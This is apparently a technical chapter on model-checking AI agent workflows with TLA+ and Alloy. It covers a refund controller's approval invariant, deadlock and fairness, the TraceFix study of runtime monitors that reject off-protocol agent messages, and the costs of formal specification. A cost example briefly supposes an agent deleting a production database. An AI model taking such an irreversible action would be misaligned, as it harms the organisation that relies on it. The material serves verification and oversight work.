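A developer can often find out early whether a search is feasible by running it with one, two and then three controllers and seeing how fast the state count grows. Software can also estimate the size of a search. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* (2025) tests an estimator on programs with parallel threads. For one program, the estimator predicted after a minute that the checker would explore about 693,000 cases, and the full search explored 705,000 in 27 minutes. For another, the one-minute estimate was nearly twice the true figure, but the five-minute estimate was within about 15%.

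## What TLA+ and Alloy check that a graph search cannot

The approval monitor can confirm that an approval comes before every payment, but not that the person approved the amount the controller pays, because a graph of control states contains no amounts. A graph search also can't check properties that don't depend on a path, such as whether a company's rules let one person do two jobs that should be done by different people.

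TLA+ and Alloy are specification languages, in which a developer describes a system and its rules as logical formulas. A program then looks for a case that breaks a rule. TLC, the checker for TLA+, searches full states breadth-first, as a hand-written script could, but it derives the states and transitions from the formulas, so the developer doesn't have to list them.

### How a TLA+ specification works

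Leslie Lamport created TLA+ to describe what a system should do before anyone writes the code. According to Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+*, a model needs an initial condition, which gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, which gives the possible steps. A TLA+ state assigns a value to every variable, so it corresponds to a full state.

An action is a formula that is true or false of a single step, not an instruction to carry it out. A variable's plain name stands for its value before the step, and the name with a prime stands for its value after. For example, `count' = count + 1` is true of a step that takes `count` from 3 to 4 and false of one that takes it from 3 to 5. The next-state relation usually consists of several actions joined by "or".

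An invariant is a formula that should be true in every reachable state. TLC tests the invariants on each state it finds. If an invariant is false, TLC prints a witness path with the value of every variable at each step.

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `==` | is defined as |
| `/\` and `\/` | and, or |
| `P => Q` | if P, then Q |
| `\A r \in Runs : P` | P is true for every run r |
| `\E r \in Runs : P` | P is true for at least one run r |
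| `<<r, 20>>` | the pair of r and 20 |
| `p[1]` | the first item of the pair p |
| `[at EXCEPT ![r] = "Plan"]` | the table `at`, with the entry for r changed to "Plan" |
| `UNCHANGED ok` | `ok` keeps its value |

### The refund controller in TLA+

Suppose that the controller asks for confirmation by opening an approval page, which shows the run and the amount. Several members of staff can open the same page, so an old page may stay on someone's screen after a colleague has asked for a revision. This specification describes any number of runs at once:

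```
---- MODULE Refund ----
CONSTANTS Runs, Amounts
VARIABLES at, draft, pages, ok
vars == <<at, draft, pages, ok>>
Plain == {<<"Intake", "Plan">>, <<"AwaitConfirm", "Plan">>,
          <<"AwaitConfirm", "Cancelled">>, <<"Execute", "Verify">>,
          <<"Verify", "Done">>, <<"Verify", "Retry">>}
Init == /\ at = [r \in Runs |-> "Intake"] /\ draft = [r \in Runs |-> 0]
        /\ pages = {} /\ ok = [r \in Runs |-> <<r, 0>>]
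Move(r, a, b) == at[r] = a /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![r] = b]
Step(r) == (\E e \in Plain : Move(r, e[1], e[2])) /\ UNCHANGED <<draft, pages, ok>>
Ask(r, a, m) == /\ Move(r, a, "AwaitConfirm") /\ draft' = [draft EXCEPT ![r] = m]
                /\ pages' = pages \cup {<<r, m>>} /\ UNCHANGED ok
Approve(r, p) == /\ p = <<r, draft[r]>> /\ Move(r, "AwaitConfirm", "Execute")
                 /\ ok' = [ok EXCEPT ![r] = p] /\ pages' = pages \ {p} /\ UNCHANGED draft
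Run(r) == \/ Step(r)
          \/ Ask(r, "Retry", draft[r])
          \/ \E m \in Amounts : Ask(r, "Plan", m)
          \/ \E p \in pages : Approve(r, p)
Ended == (\A r \in Runs : at[r] \in {"Done", "Cancelled"}) /\ UNCHANGED vars
Next == Ended \/ \E r \in Runs : Run(r)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
PaysApproved == \A r \in Runs : at[r] = "Execute" => ok[r] = <<r, draft[r]>>
====
```

Line by line, it reads as follows.

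- `CONSTANTS` names values that the developer supplies for each check, here the runs A and B and the amounts $20 and $50.
- `VARIABLES` names the parts of a full state. For each run, `at` is the control state, `draft` is the amount it will pay and `ok` is the page behind its latest approval. `pages` is the set of open approval pages. The next line groups all four under the name `vars`.
- `Plain` lists the six transitions that change only the control state.
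- `Init` starts every run at Intake, with no amount, open page or approval. The expression `[r \in Runs |-> "Intake"]` is a table with the entry "Intake" for every run.
- `Move` is true of a step that takes run r from control state a to control state b.
- `Step` takes one of the plain transitions and leaves the other variables alone.
- `Ask` moves a run to AwaitConfirm, sets its amount to m and opens a page for it.
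- `Approve` requires a page that shows this run and its current amount. It moves the run to Execute, records the page and closes it.
- `Run` joins everything a run can do. After a failed payment it asks again about the same amount, and from Plan it can draft any amount, since the model might write either.
- `Ended` lets the system stand still once every run has finished.
- `Next` allows one run at a time to move, in any order.
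- `Spec` requires the first state to satisfy `Init`, and every step either to satisfy `Next` or to change nothing.
- `PaysApproved` is the invariant. Whenever a run is at Execute, its approval must be for that run and that amount.

The `UNCHANGED` clauses are necessary because a formula that doesn't mention a variable's new value would let the variable take any value. TLC stops with an error in such cases, according to the online guide Learn TLA+. The developer gives the constants and the invariant in a separate file, using the format described in TLA+'s *TLC Configuration*.

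One run can reach 48 full states. The two runs don't affect each other, so together they can reach 48², or 2,304, and the invariant is true in all of them.

### Approving $20 and paying $50

Suppose the developer writes the first condition of `Approve` as `p[1] = r`, which checks that the page belongs to this run but not that it shows the current amount. TLC then finds a violation five steps from the start. Run B stays at Intake throughout, and run A goes through these states:

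| Control state | Draft | Open pages | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | none | none | none |
| Plan | none | none | none |
| AwaitConfirm | $20 | $20 | none |
| Plan | $20 | $20 | none |
| AwaitConfirm | $50 | $20, $50 | none |
| Execute | $50 | $50 | $20 |

One staff member asks for a revision, the model raises the refund to $50, and a colleague presses "approve" on the old page. The control graph is the same in the correct and faulty versions, and every payment directly follows an approve transition, so the approval monitor would accept both.

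A condition that checks only the amount, `p[2] = draft[r]`, is also wrong. If both runs are waiting to pay $20, an approval of A's page can release B's payment, which may go to a different customer. TLC finds this fault in five steps with two runs, but a check with a single run would pass. Ferrando produced the same fault by removing the incident from each approval.

Mixed-up approvals are harder to spot when a payment needs two of them. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard from the company EMILIA Protocol, guards against combining signatures from separate attempts to approve a payment. Each attempt gets a random identifier, and every approver's signature covers it.

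The refund specification counts two open pages for the same run and amount as one, because `pages` is a set. To check that no page can be used for two payments, a developer would have to number the pages.

### Deadlock and intended endings

TLC reports a deadlock when it reaches a state from which `Next` allows no step, but a program that ends normally also reaches such a state. Lamport says in *Session 5 Termination* that a program terminates if it stops when we want it to and deadlocks if it stops when we don't. The formulas don't show which endings are intended, so the developer has to declare them.

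`Ended` adds a step from each finished state to itself. Without it, TLC would report a deadlock after six steps, when staff have rejected both refunds. Switching off the deadlock check would remove that report but would also hide real deadlocks.

TLC ignores steps that change nothing when it checks for deadlock, even though `Spec` allows them. Merz (2023), in *About stuttering steps and deadlock in TLC*, explains that every state has such a step, so no state would be deadlocked if these steps counted. For the same reason, adding `UNCHANGED vars` to `Next` without the condition on finished runs would disable the check.

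Other parts of a model can disable it by accident. If the specification included the connection to the payment service, which can fail or recover at any time, every state would have a next step. TLC would then miss a run stuck at Verify after its last retry. An extra invariant solves this:

```
\A r \in Runs : at[r] \in {"Done", "Cancelled"} \/ ENABLED Run(r)
```

`ENABLED` means the action is possible in the current state, so every unfinished run must be able to move. This check suits the refund controller, whose runs never wait for each other, but it would raise false alarms for controllers that share locks, where waiting is normal.

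### Liveness under fairness

An invariant can't require that something eventually happens. For that, TLA+ has the operators `<>P`, which means that P is true at some point, and `P ~> Q`, which means that whenever P is true, Q is true then or later. A useful requirement for the refund controller is that an approved payment either succeeds or comes back to a person:

```
Settles == \A r \in Runs : (at[r] = "Execute") ~> (at[r] \in {"Done", "AwaitConfirm"})
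```

With `Spec` as it stands, TLC rejects this. A run can enter Execute and stay there forever, because `Spec` allows steps that change nothing and never requires anything to happen. Such a run represents a program that has crashed. To exclude it, the developer adds a fairness condition:

```
Fair == \A r \in Runs : WF_vars(at[r] /= "AwaitConfirm" /\ Run(r))
```

WF stands for weak fairness, which means that if an action is possible in every state from some point on, it must happen infinitely often (Lamport 2019, *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*). `Fair` therefore makes each run keep moving until it ends or reaches AwaitConfirm, so `Settles` holds. `Fair` deliberately doesn't require a person to answer. Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties* distinguishes in the same way between a worker process and a user, who can always log off.

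Showing that every run ends takes stronger assumptions. "Approve or reject" needs strong fairness, which requires an action to happen infinitely often if it is possible infinitely often. Weak fairness isn't enough because a reviewer who keeps asking for revisions keeps sending the run back to Plan, where neither answer is possible. Every run ends if "approve or reject" and successful payment have strong fairness and the remaining steps have weak fairness.

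A fairness condition should not forbid a step that `Next` allows. If a developer assumed that every run reaches Done, the specification would exclude all runs that staff reject, and TLC could report that a liveness property holds without checking those runs. Lamport proves that weak and strong fairness conditions avoid this problem when they apply to actions that are part of `Next`.

TLC takes much longer to check liveness than invariants, so Learn TLA+ recommends using smaller constants for liveness checks. The counterexamples may also be longer than necessary. Lamport says that many engineers check only invariants, and that in practice wrong actions are more common and harder to find than missing ones.

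### Alloy and questions about structure

Alloy describes a system as sets of things and relations between them. A model doesn't have to include a starting state or steps, so Alloy suits rules about who holds which role or which tool belongs to which agent.

Suppose a company requires different people to draft and approve refunds, so nobody may hold both roles. Anyone can name stand-ins for when they are away, and a stand-in can name further stand-ins. Can one person still end up able to both draft and approve refunds?

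```
enum Role { Drafter, Approver }
sig Person { roles: set Role, standIn: set Person }
fact { all p: Person | lone p.roles }
fun powers[p: Person]: set Role { p.*~standIn.roles }
assert TwoPeople { no p: Person | Drafter + Approver in powers[p] }
check TwoPeople for 4
```

The first line defines the two roles. The second introduces a set of people, each with any number of roles and stand-ins. The `fact` is a constraint on every case, here that each person has at most one role (`lone`).

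The fourth line defines `powers` as a person's own role and the roles of everyone they stand in for, directly or through others. The relation `standIn` leads from an absent employee to a stand-in, `~` reverses it, and `*` follows the reversed relation zero or more times. The `assert` line states that nobody has both powers, and `check` looks for a counterexample with up to four people.

Alloy finds, for example, that if Ana is a drafter and Ben, an approver, names her as his stand-in, she can draft a refund and approve it herself.

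With exactly four people, there are about 5.3 million ways to assign roles and stand-ins, and with ten, about 7.5 × 10³⁴. To avoid trying them one by one, Alloy translates the constraints and the opposite of the claim into one large formula of true-or-false variables, such as "Ben has named Ana", and gives it to a SAT solver. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the claim is true for every case within the limit, which Alloy calls the scope.

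### Why small scopes find most faults

Daniel Jackson, who led Alloy's design, called the idea behind this method the small scope hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most design faults have a counterexample with only a few elements, so checking every small case finds more faults than testing a selection of large ones.

The hypothesis describes what usually happens, but a particular design can be an exception. Suppose the company tries to fix the problem by forbidding drafters and approvers to name each other as stand-ins. A check with two people passes, but a check with three fails because Ben can name Cy, who has neither role, and Cy can name Ana.

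If a stand-in must already have exactly the same role as the person they replace, the check passes. The result holds for companies of any size because everyone along a chain of stand-ins has the same role, so nobody gains a second one. Without such an argument, raising the scope until checks become too slow gives more confidence but no guarantee.

### Changing state in Alloy 6

Alloy had no built-in notion of time until Alloy 6, which added the keyword `var` for sets and relations that can change, primes for values in the next state, and operators such as `always` and `eventually`. It also has operators for the past, which make some rules easier to write. For example, the rule "Every payment follows an approval" becomes `always (pay implies once approve)`, where `once` means now or earlier.

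If roles can change, the rule that nobody holds both at the same time is too weak. An employee could draft a refund on Monday, move to the approvals team on Tuesday and approve it. The following claim uses `once` to look for people in this position:

```
always no p: Person | Approver in powers[p] and once (Drafter in powers[p])
```

A counterexample needs one person and two states. The claim would also fail for someone who changed jobs and never handled an old refund again, so a full model would record who drafted each refund and check that someone else approved it.

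Alloy limits the number of steps as well as the number of elements. With the default limit of 10 steps, it would miss the refund controller's deadlock at Verify, which is 16 transitions from the start. Alloy can search without a step limit by using the separate programs NuSMV or nuXmv, but the search may take too long or run out of memory.

Alloy also treats every run as an infinite sequence of states. If a model doesn't allow steps that change nothing, a run that deadlocks can't continue, so Alloy leaves it out and may report no counterexample. To detect deadlocks, the developer has to allow such steps and specify that an unfinished run must be able to change state.

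### Choosing a tool

TLA+ suits questions about the order of events when several runs or agents act at once, especially if the answer depends on data. Alloy suits questions about permissions, roles and other structures. It also helps with exploring a design because it can draw examples that satisfy the rules. The graph search with a monitor is enough to check a confirmation rule on a controller that takes one step at a time.

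Three other tools overlap with these:

- SPIN checks processes that exchange messages, written in a language close to ordinary programming, and suits communication protocols.
- NuSMV searches sets of states symbolically or to a fixed depth, and suits finite models with many true-or-false variables.
- Quint offers the logic of TLA+ in a syntax that looks like modern programming, with types and a simulator, and suits developers who find TLA+ notation off-putting.

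TLA+ can also compare two versions of a workflow. Specifications and properties are both formulas, so TLC can check whether the old version allows every run of the new one. But TLA+ can't express probabilities, such as Lamport's example that 99% of possible runs end correctly, so it can't help judge how often a language model will choose a bad branch.

A claim that covers systems of every size needs a proof. *Lean4Agent* uses the proof assistant Lean to check that each step of a workflow receives what it needs from earlier steps. The proof assumes that the language model does each step correctly when given the right inputs.

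Some designs need several tools. Schrock's draft standard requires that each approval cover one exact action, that the system use it at most once, and that whoever proposes an action not approve it. The project maintains models in TLA+, Alloy and Tamarin (a tool for security protocols) and rechecks them automatically when the software changes.

### TraceFix: using counterexamples to repair a protocol

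Xia and colleagues had a language model write the specifications and used TLC to correct them. Their system, TraceFix, starts from a task description in ordinary language, such as seven agents producing a survey paper, and works in five stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 lists the agents, the locks and other resources they share, and the channels on which they may send each other messages.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles ordinary programming and translates automatically into TLA+.
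3. TLC checks that there is no deadlock, that two agents never hold the same lock, and that no lock is still held and no message still unread at the end.
4. If TLC finds a fault, the model reads the counterexample and edits the steps, and TLC checks again.
5. The checked steps go into the agents' prompts. During a run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that doesn't fit the list from the first stage.

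All 48 tasks in their benchmark eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5%) on the first attempt. Those 30 were 14 of the 16 easy tasks, 12 of the 16 medium ones and 4 of the 16 hard ones. No task needed more than four repairs. The protocols had between 30 and 7.7 million reachable states, and TLC usually checked one in less than a second.

Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. None came from the nine tasks that used only locks, because the model had every agent take locks in alphabetical order. The deadlocks came from messages between agents. In the survey task, a data analyst served each of four researchers once and then stopped. When a reviewer sent one researcher's section back, the researcher asked the analyst for new figures and waited forever, as did the reviewer and the editor. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. After the repair, the analyst kept serving requests until every researcher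 had finished.

Xia and colleagues tested whether the default limit of three waiting messages per channel had hidden any faults. They repeated the check on five hard tasks with 16 to 21 channels each, using limits of three, five and seven. Four tasks passed at every limit, which fits the small scope hypothesis. The check on the fifth timed out at all three limits, even with five minutes per check.

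They then ran the agents on simulated versions of all 48 tasks, with up to two deliberate faults per run. They compared four ways of coordinating the agents:

- Monitored agents had the checked steps in their prompts, and a monitor rejected messages and lock requests that didn't fit the list.
- Prompt-only agents had the same tools and prompts based on the same protocol, but no such monitor.
- Mediated agents left all locks and messages to a central program that made violations impossible.
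- Chat-only agents shared a chat room and had no locks, channels or protocol.

The table shows results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per method. In a livelock, agents keep acting but never get closer to finishing.

| Method | Runs with deadlock or livelock | Runs meeting all objectives | Average share of objectives met | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
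| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 7.3% |
| Mediated | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 1.9% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% |

The mediated agents had the fewest deadlocks but fully completed fewer than half of their runs, because the central program could not adapt when a tool failed. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated agents, and by 30 to 36 points for the other two groups.

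The prompt-only agents also had the verified protocol, so their larger drop shows the value of enforcing it during the run, not of checking it beforehand. Xia and colleagues instead present the difference as a benefit of the verified protocol.

A separate experiment on 15 tasks isolated the effect of checking by comparing protocols that had failed TLC with ones that had passed, using the monitored method for both. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% to 14.1% of runs, or from 42 runs to 19 if the 270 runs were split evenly. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The gap was largest when tools failed, because failures send agents into the retries and revisions that the rejected protocols handled badly. The experiment covered only protocols with a version that TLC had rejected, so it doesn't measure the benefit of checking a protocol that is right at the first attempt.

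In one of these tasks, the faulty protocol let a developer agent hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let a testing agent do the reverse. None of its nine runs was recorded as a deadlock or livelock. But with two injected faults, the agents met 70.8% of their objectives, compared with 100% under the repaired protocol.

Some deadlocks remained because the monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps. TLC had checked that order, but during a run it is only an instruction in the agent's prompt. An agent can take two permitted locks in the wrong order, and the monitor will accept both requests. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's current step, as a controller with a transition table already does. The controller would still need transitions for failed tools, or it could get stuck as the mediated agents did.

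Xia and colleagues didn't have TLC check liveness, so it couldn't detect livelocks, and some of the remaining failures may be livelocks. They left liveness out because many valid protocols can loop forever, for instance when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft, and would fail a check that every run ends. Assuming strong fairness for the reviewer's approval would exclude those endless rejections and let TLC check for other loops, but that assumption is risky for a language model.

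## When a formal specification is worth its cost

To use a formal specification, an engineer has to learn the language, write the specification, run the checker and deal with what it finds, and keep the specification in step with the code. AI has made the first two much faster, but a person still has to decide what the specification should require.

### What Amazon's engineers spent and found

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that Amazon engineers used TLA+ on ten large systems, and gives details for six components. Both junior and senior engineers learned the language from scratch and got useful results within two to three weeks, some of them in their spare time.

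| Component | Lines of specification | What checking found |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage, network algorithm | 804 | two bugs, then others in proposed optimizations |
| S3 storage, redistribution of data | 645 | one bug, then another in the first fix |
| DynamoDB database, replication | 939 | three bugs |
| EBS storage, volume management | 102 | three bugs |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | none, and it missed a liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
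| Lock manager, replication | 318 | one bug |

One of the DynamoDB bugs could lose customers' data. Triggering it took at least 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and long stress tests had all missed it. Checking DynamoDB took a cluster of ten machines, but other checks needed far fewer resources. One engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying an algorithm with a bug that had taken months of testing to find. TLC found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed didn't work.

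These figures come from the people who promoted TLA+ inside Amazon, and the early users were probably keener than most. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a later review by Brooker and Desai, reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. Amazon has therefore been developing P since 2019. In P, programmers describe a design as state machines that exchange messages. TLA+ remained in use, and AWS (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories. But Brooker and Desai still list the steep learning curve among the main barriers to formal methods.

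Newcombe and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the code correctly implements the checked design. In 2023, Amazon partly addressed this problem with PObserve, a tool that compares logs from tests and live systems with the P specification. It can find mismatches only in runs that have happened.

Maintaining a specification can also be worth the effort. When DynamoDB's designer later added a way to move data between data centres, he extended the existing specification, and TLC found a bug in the new design before it reached customers.

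Specifying a design usually takes less work than specifying finished code. Amazon's engineers could leave most of the detail in their programs out of their specifications. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that modelling an existing system's code takes months to years of expert work.

### How well AI writes TLA+

Cheng and colleagues tested whether AI could do that expert work. They gave four models the source code of eleven real systems and compared the specifications they wrote with logs of the systems running. All four models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock with about 200 lines of code. On Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a specification that reached the comparison with the logs when the models worked directly from the code, and it matched the code on 8% of the actions. Across the benchmark,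 the specifications violated 8.3% of the required safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

The same team has since tested newer models and published the results through SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers. Most models now write valid TLA+ almost every time, but even the leading ones average about 46% on matching the real system and 41% on the required properties. Gemini 3.1 scored highest on properties, at 81%.

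Many of the remaining errors came from copying textbooks. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, a server replaces another server's old vote when a new one arrives. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both votes, as textbooks commonly do, so it could count votes that the real server had discarded. A model that specifies a refund controller could make the same kind of mistake. For example, it might give each approval a unique number when the real controller stores a single "approved" value, and TLC would then pass a design that differs from the real controller.

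Agents that can read the code and run the tools do much better. Specula, an agent built by the same team, gets full marks on the current tasks for both matching the system and satisfying the properties. The team also reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can read a repository, decide what to model and carry out the whole specification process.

Writing a specification from a description in ordinary language is a different task, and two 2026 studies found low success rates. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, some quite small, without giving them feedback from the TLC model checker. At best, 26.6% of the specifications were valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed TLC.

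*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest model wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but correct TLA+ only 16% of the time. Part of the difficulty was guessing the names that the test expected, and the best result rose to 26% when the models were given them. The grading rules mattered even more. A specification can pass because nothing ever happens in it, or because the property it satisfies is trivial. The share of the same outputs counted as correct ranged from 1.7% to 10.0%, depending on whether the graders excluded such passes.

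The success rate is much higher for small protocols when the AI gets feedback from the TLC model checker. In the TraceFix study, 62.5% passed at the first attempt and the rest passed after repairs. A team that wants AI to write its specification should therefore let the AI run the checker.

### Why the right property is still hard to write

In SysMoBench and TraceFix, people had already decided which properties to check. A company that specifies its own workflow has to choose them itself, and a mistake can go unnoticed because the check often passes even when the property is wrong.

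Suppose a model writes the refund controller's invariant with a small slip in the name of a state:

```
PaysApproved == \A r \in Runs : at[r] = "Executing" => ok[r] = <<r, draft[r]>>
```

The invariant refers to "Executing", but the state's name is "Execute". No run is ever at "Executing", so the invariant is true whatever the controller does, and TLC reports no error even if the controller pays refunds that nobody approved.

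In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal language kept their meaning. The benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests how well models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language for planning problems. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on such translations, got the task right in 34.2% of its translations.

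Both models date from 2024, and many of their errors came from repeatedly adding object types that the benchmark's version of the tasks doesn't use. The figures also concern starting positions and goals, not safety rules, so they are only indirect evidence about approval policies.

Newer results are mixed. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini up to two chances to repair each translation. The model got 26.7% right on Planetarium, or 41.7% after seeing one worked example. It got 84.2% right without an example on another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, which uses templates to produce its descriptions from the formal version, so the wording is already close to the answer. As with GPT-4.1-mini, translations by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often passed every automatic check but matched the intended task less reliably.

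A second model is a poor safeguard against translation errors. Rosa and colleagues had a language model judge whether each translation was faithful. When they checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The model had accepted three of the seven wrong translations.

A better safeguard is to break the specification on purpose. If a developer removes the condition that an approval page must show the current amount, TLC should report a run that approves $20 and pays $50. With the misspelled invariant, TLC reports no error, which shows that the invariant does nothing. The person responsible for the policy should also read each property in plain language, because breaking the specification can't reveal a rule that nobody thought of.

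### An orchestrator specified before anyone built it

Mirzenco (2026), in *Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation*, describes a team that used TLA+ on an AI product from the start. The product's controller coordinates outside services that analyse images, write text, search and generate video. The team modelled each service as a step that could return any of a fixed set of outcomes, such as success or a timeout. The team wrote one specification for the server, with about 58,000 states, and one for the user interface, with about 30,000.

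TLC found three design faults:

- The controller could reset a video task to idle and start it again while the first attempt was still running.
- With one or two retries allowed, everything worked. With three, the page loaded normally but the video was missing, and the customer would still have paid for it.
- Internal storage identifiers could end up in the text sent to an outside AI model.

A search limited to two retries would have missed the fault that occurs at three, which shows the danger of setting limits too low. The faults are ordinary, and a workflow with slow outside services and automatic retries could easily contain them.

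Mirzenco reports no logic failures in the first three months of live use, but this is weak evidence for the method. The team has not published the specification, and no second team built the same product without one. Careful tests might have found some of the three faults, although Mirzenco believes they would have surfaced only in production. TLA+ was useful here for describing overlapping tasks, not for the size of the search, since a short script could have searched 58,000 states.

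### Generating the specification and the code together

A team can reduce the work of keeping the specification and the code consistent by generating both from one source. *TLA PreCheck*, an open-source tool, does this for state machines written in a restricted form of TypeScript. From one file, it generates a TLA+ specification, the functions that the program calls to change state, and constraints for the database.

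The restricted language has 13 kinds of expression, each with exactly one translation into TLA+ and one meaning in TypeScript. TLC searches the TLA+ specification, and a breadth-first search explores the TypeScript version. The tool compares the two state graphs and fails the build if they differ. This comparison catches translation errors that an ordinary code generator could introduce unnoticed.

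The tool's larger example manages agent runs that users can start and cancel, with at most one active run per user. TLC checked 29 million states in under three minutes. For everyday changes, the makers suggest a search with two users and three runs, and a larger one each night. The tool first estimates the number of states and stops if the estimate exceeds the developer's limit.

The makers' claim that the specification and the code can't diverge is true only of state changes that go through the generated functions. The comparison covers only the numbers of users and runs that the developer chose. It also doesn't prevent a repeated payment if the controller crashes between paying a refund and saving its new state. A wrong rule in the source file would appear in both the specification and the code, so their graphs would still match.

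### Whether cheap proofs make the search unnecessary

Andrew Helwer, who has written a guide to building model checkers like TLC, argues in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) that these tools are losing their main advantage.

He says that until 2026 a team could either prove a design correct with a great deal of effort, or check a small version of it with about 20% of the effort and get perhaps 80% of the confidence. These numbers are a rule of thumb.

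He then argues that proofs have become cheap, because automated theorem proving improved greatly in the summer of 2026. Results in mathematics support this. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write computer-checked mathematical proofs, four models had perfect scores by the end of October. Three of them cost between $0.56 and $2.70 per problem.

Machines' success at proving mathematical theorems carries over to software only if proofs about software are no harder. Helwer thinks these proofs mostly involve many tedious steps and little deep mathematics, which should suit a machine. Helwer's view is plausible, and the SOTERIA system already uses a program verifier to prove that each new agent plan follows the rules, but ProofBench doesn't test that view.

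His last premise is that people don't need to understand a proof if they trust the program that checks it. That seems right, but they still need to understand the statement being proved, because a correct proof of the misspelled invariant would be worthless.

If all of this is correct, a team can get full confidence with less effort than partial confidence used to take. Helwer therefore expects the field to split between formal proofs and deterministic simulation, which runs the real program in a fully controlled environment so testers can repeat any sequence of events exactly.

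The main reply is that an exhaustive search is easy to understand and produces concrete counterexamples. Any programmer can follow a breadth-first search, and when a design is wrong, the witness path shows the steps that break it. A failed proof attempt may mean the design is wrong, or only that the prover wasn't good enough. Helwer accepts that ease of understanding matters, but predicts that too few people will value it enough to keep exhaustive search tools relevant.

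A stronger reply is that some agent controllers are small enough to search completely, whereas the argument assumes that a search covers only a small version of the system. The refund controller with a limit of three retries has 28 combinations of control state and retry count. A search covers all of them, so a proof would add nothing for a rule that depends only on control state and retry count. Proofs become attractive when the number of simultaneous runs has no limit. Even then, it makes sense to search a small version first, because most designs are wrong at the first attempt and a counterexample shows what to fix.

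### When a script is enough

A script is enough for a single controller that takes one step at a time and has a few variables with small ranges. The script can search every full state, and the whole team can read it. It is enough to find most of the faults in the refund controller.

A specification becomes worthwhile when at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Runs overlap.** Runs can share locks, approval pages or a budget, and the search has to cover every order in which they act. A script can do this, but its author ends up writing a model checker. One S3 team at Amazon was considering a Java program to explore its state machine by brute force, and used TLA+ instead.
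- **Messages can get lost or arrive twice.** If the bank's reply gets lost, the controller can't tell a failed payment from a successful one. In TLA+, a developer can add one action that drops any waiting message, and TLC tries it at every point in every run.
- **Approvals carry data.** The search then has to compare amounts and accounts as well as follow steps.
- **A fault would be irreversible.** Teams usually learn about their remaining faults from live runs, which is too late for a deleted database. If the script leaves out a variable that could lead to such a fault, the more detailed model is worth the effort.

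Neither method predicts overload. Newcombe and colleagues describe how a brief slowdown can make clients time out and retry, which adds load and slows the system further. No single step is wrong, so an ordinary check passes. Agents that retry failed tool calls can cause the same problem, which a team has to look for with load tests or simulations.

### A break-even calculation

A specification pays for itself if

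*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *C* is the extra cost of a formal specification compared with a script. *L* is the loss from a fault that the script and ordinary tests would miss. *p* is the chance that the design contains such a fault, the specification reveals it, and the fault would otherwise have caused the loss.

Suppose an engineer's day costs $1,000. Learning TLA+ and writing the specification take 15 days, the upper end of Amazon's range, and upkeep takes another 10 over two years. A script takes five days in total. The specification then costs $20,000 more than the script. If AI does most of the writing and cuts the specification's total from 25 days to 10, the extra cost falls to $5,000.

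The loss estimates for the two payment controllers assume that a staff member approves an old page, the controller pays a newer, higher amount, and this fault affects 60 payments before anyone notices. The refund controller overpays each affected customer by $30. A controller with the same states that pays suppliers' invoices overpays by $5,000 each time. The last row adds an agent that deletes a production database, at an assumed cost of $2 million.

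| Fault | Loss | Chance needed without AI | Chance needed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 refunds, each $30 too high | $1,800 | never pays | never pays |
| 60 invoices, each $5,000 too high | $300,000 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Deleted database | $2 million | 1% | 0.25% |

Whether a specification is worth writing depends more on the size of the loss than on the cost of writing it. AI cuts the specification's cost relative to the script by a factor of four, but the losses in the table differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A specification for small refunds would cost more than it saved even if the fault were certain to occur, while one for the invoices could save more than it cost even if it were written without AI.

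The chance of finding a fault is harder to estimate. Checking found bugs in five of the six Amazon components, but those components were unusually complex and were selected for the article. An agent workflow with overlapping runs and unreliable services will have a lower chance, though 6.7% doesn't seem a high estimate for one. If a script already searches every full state of a controller and checks the same rules, the chance is practically zero, and a specification isn't worth writing however large the potential loss.
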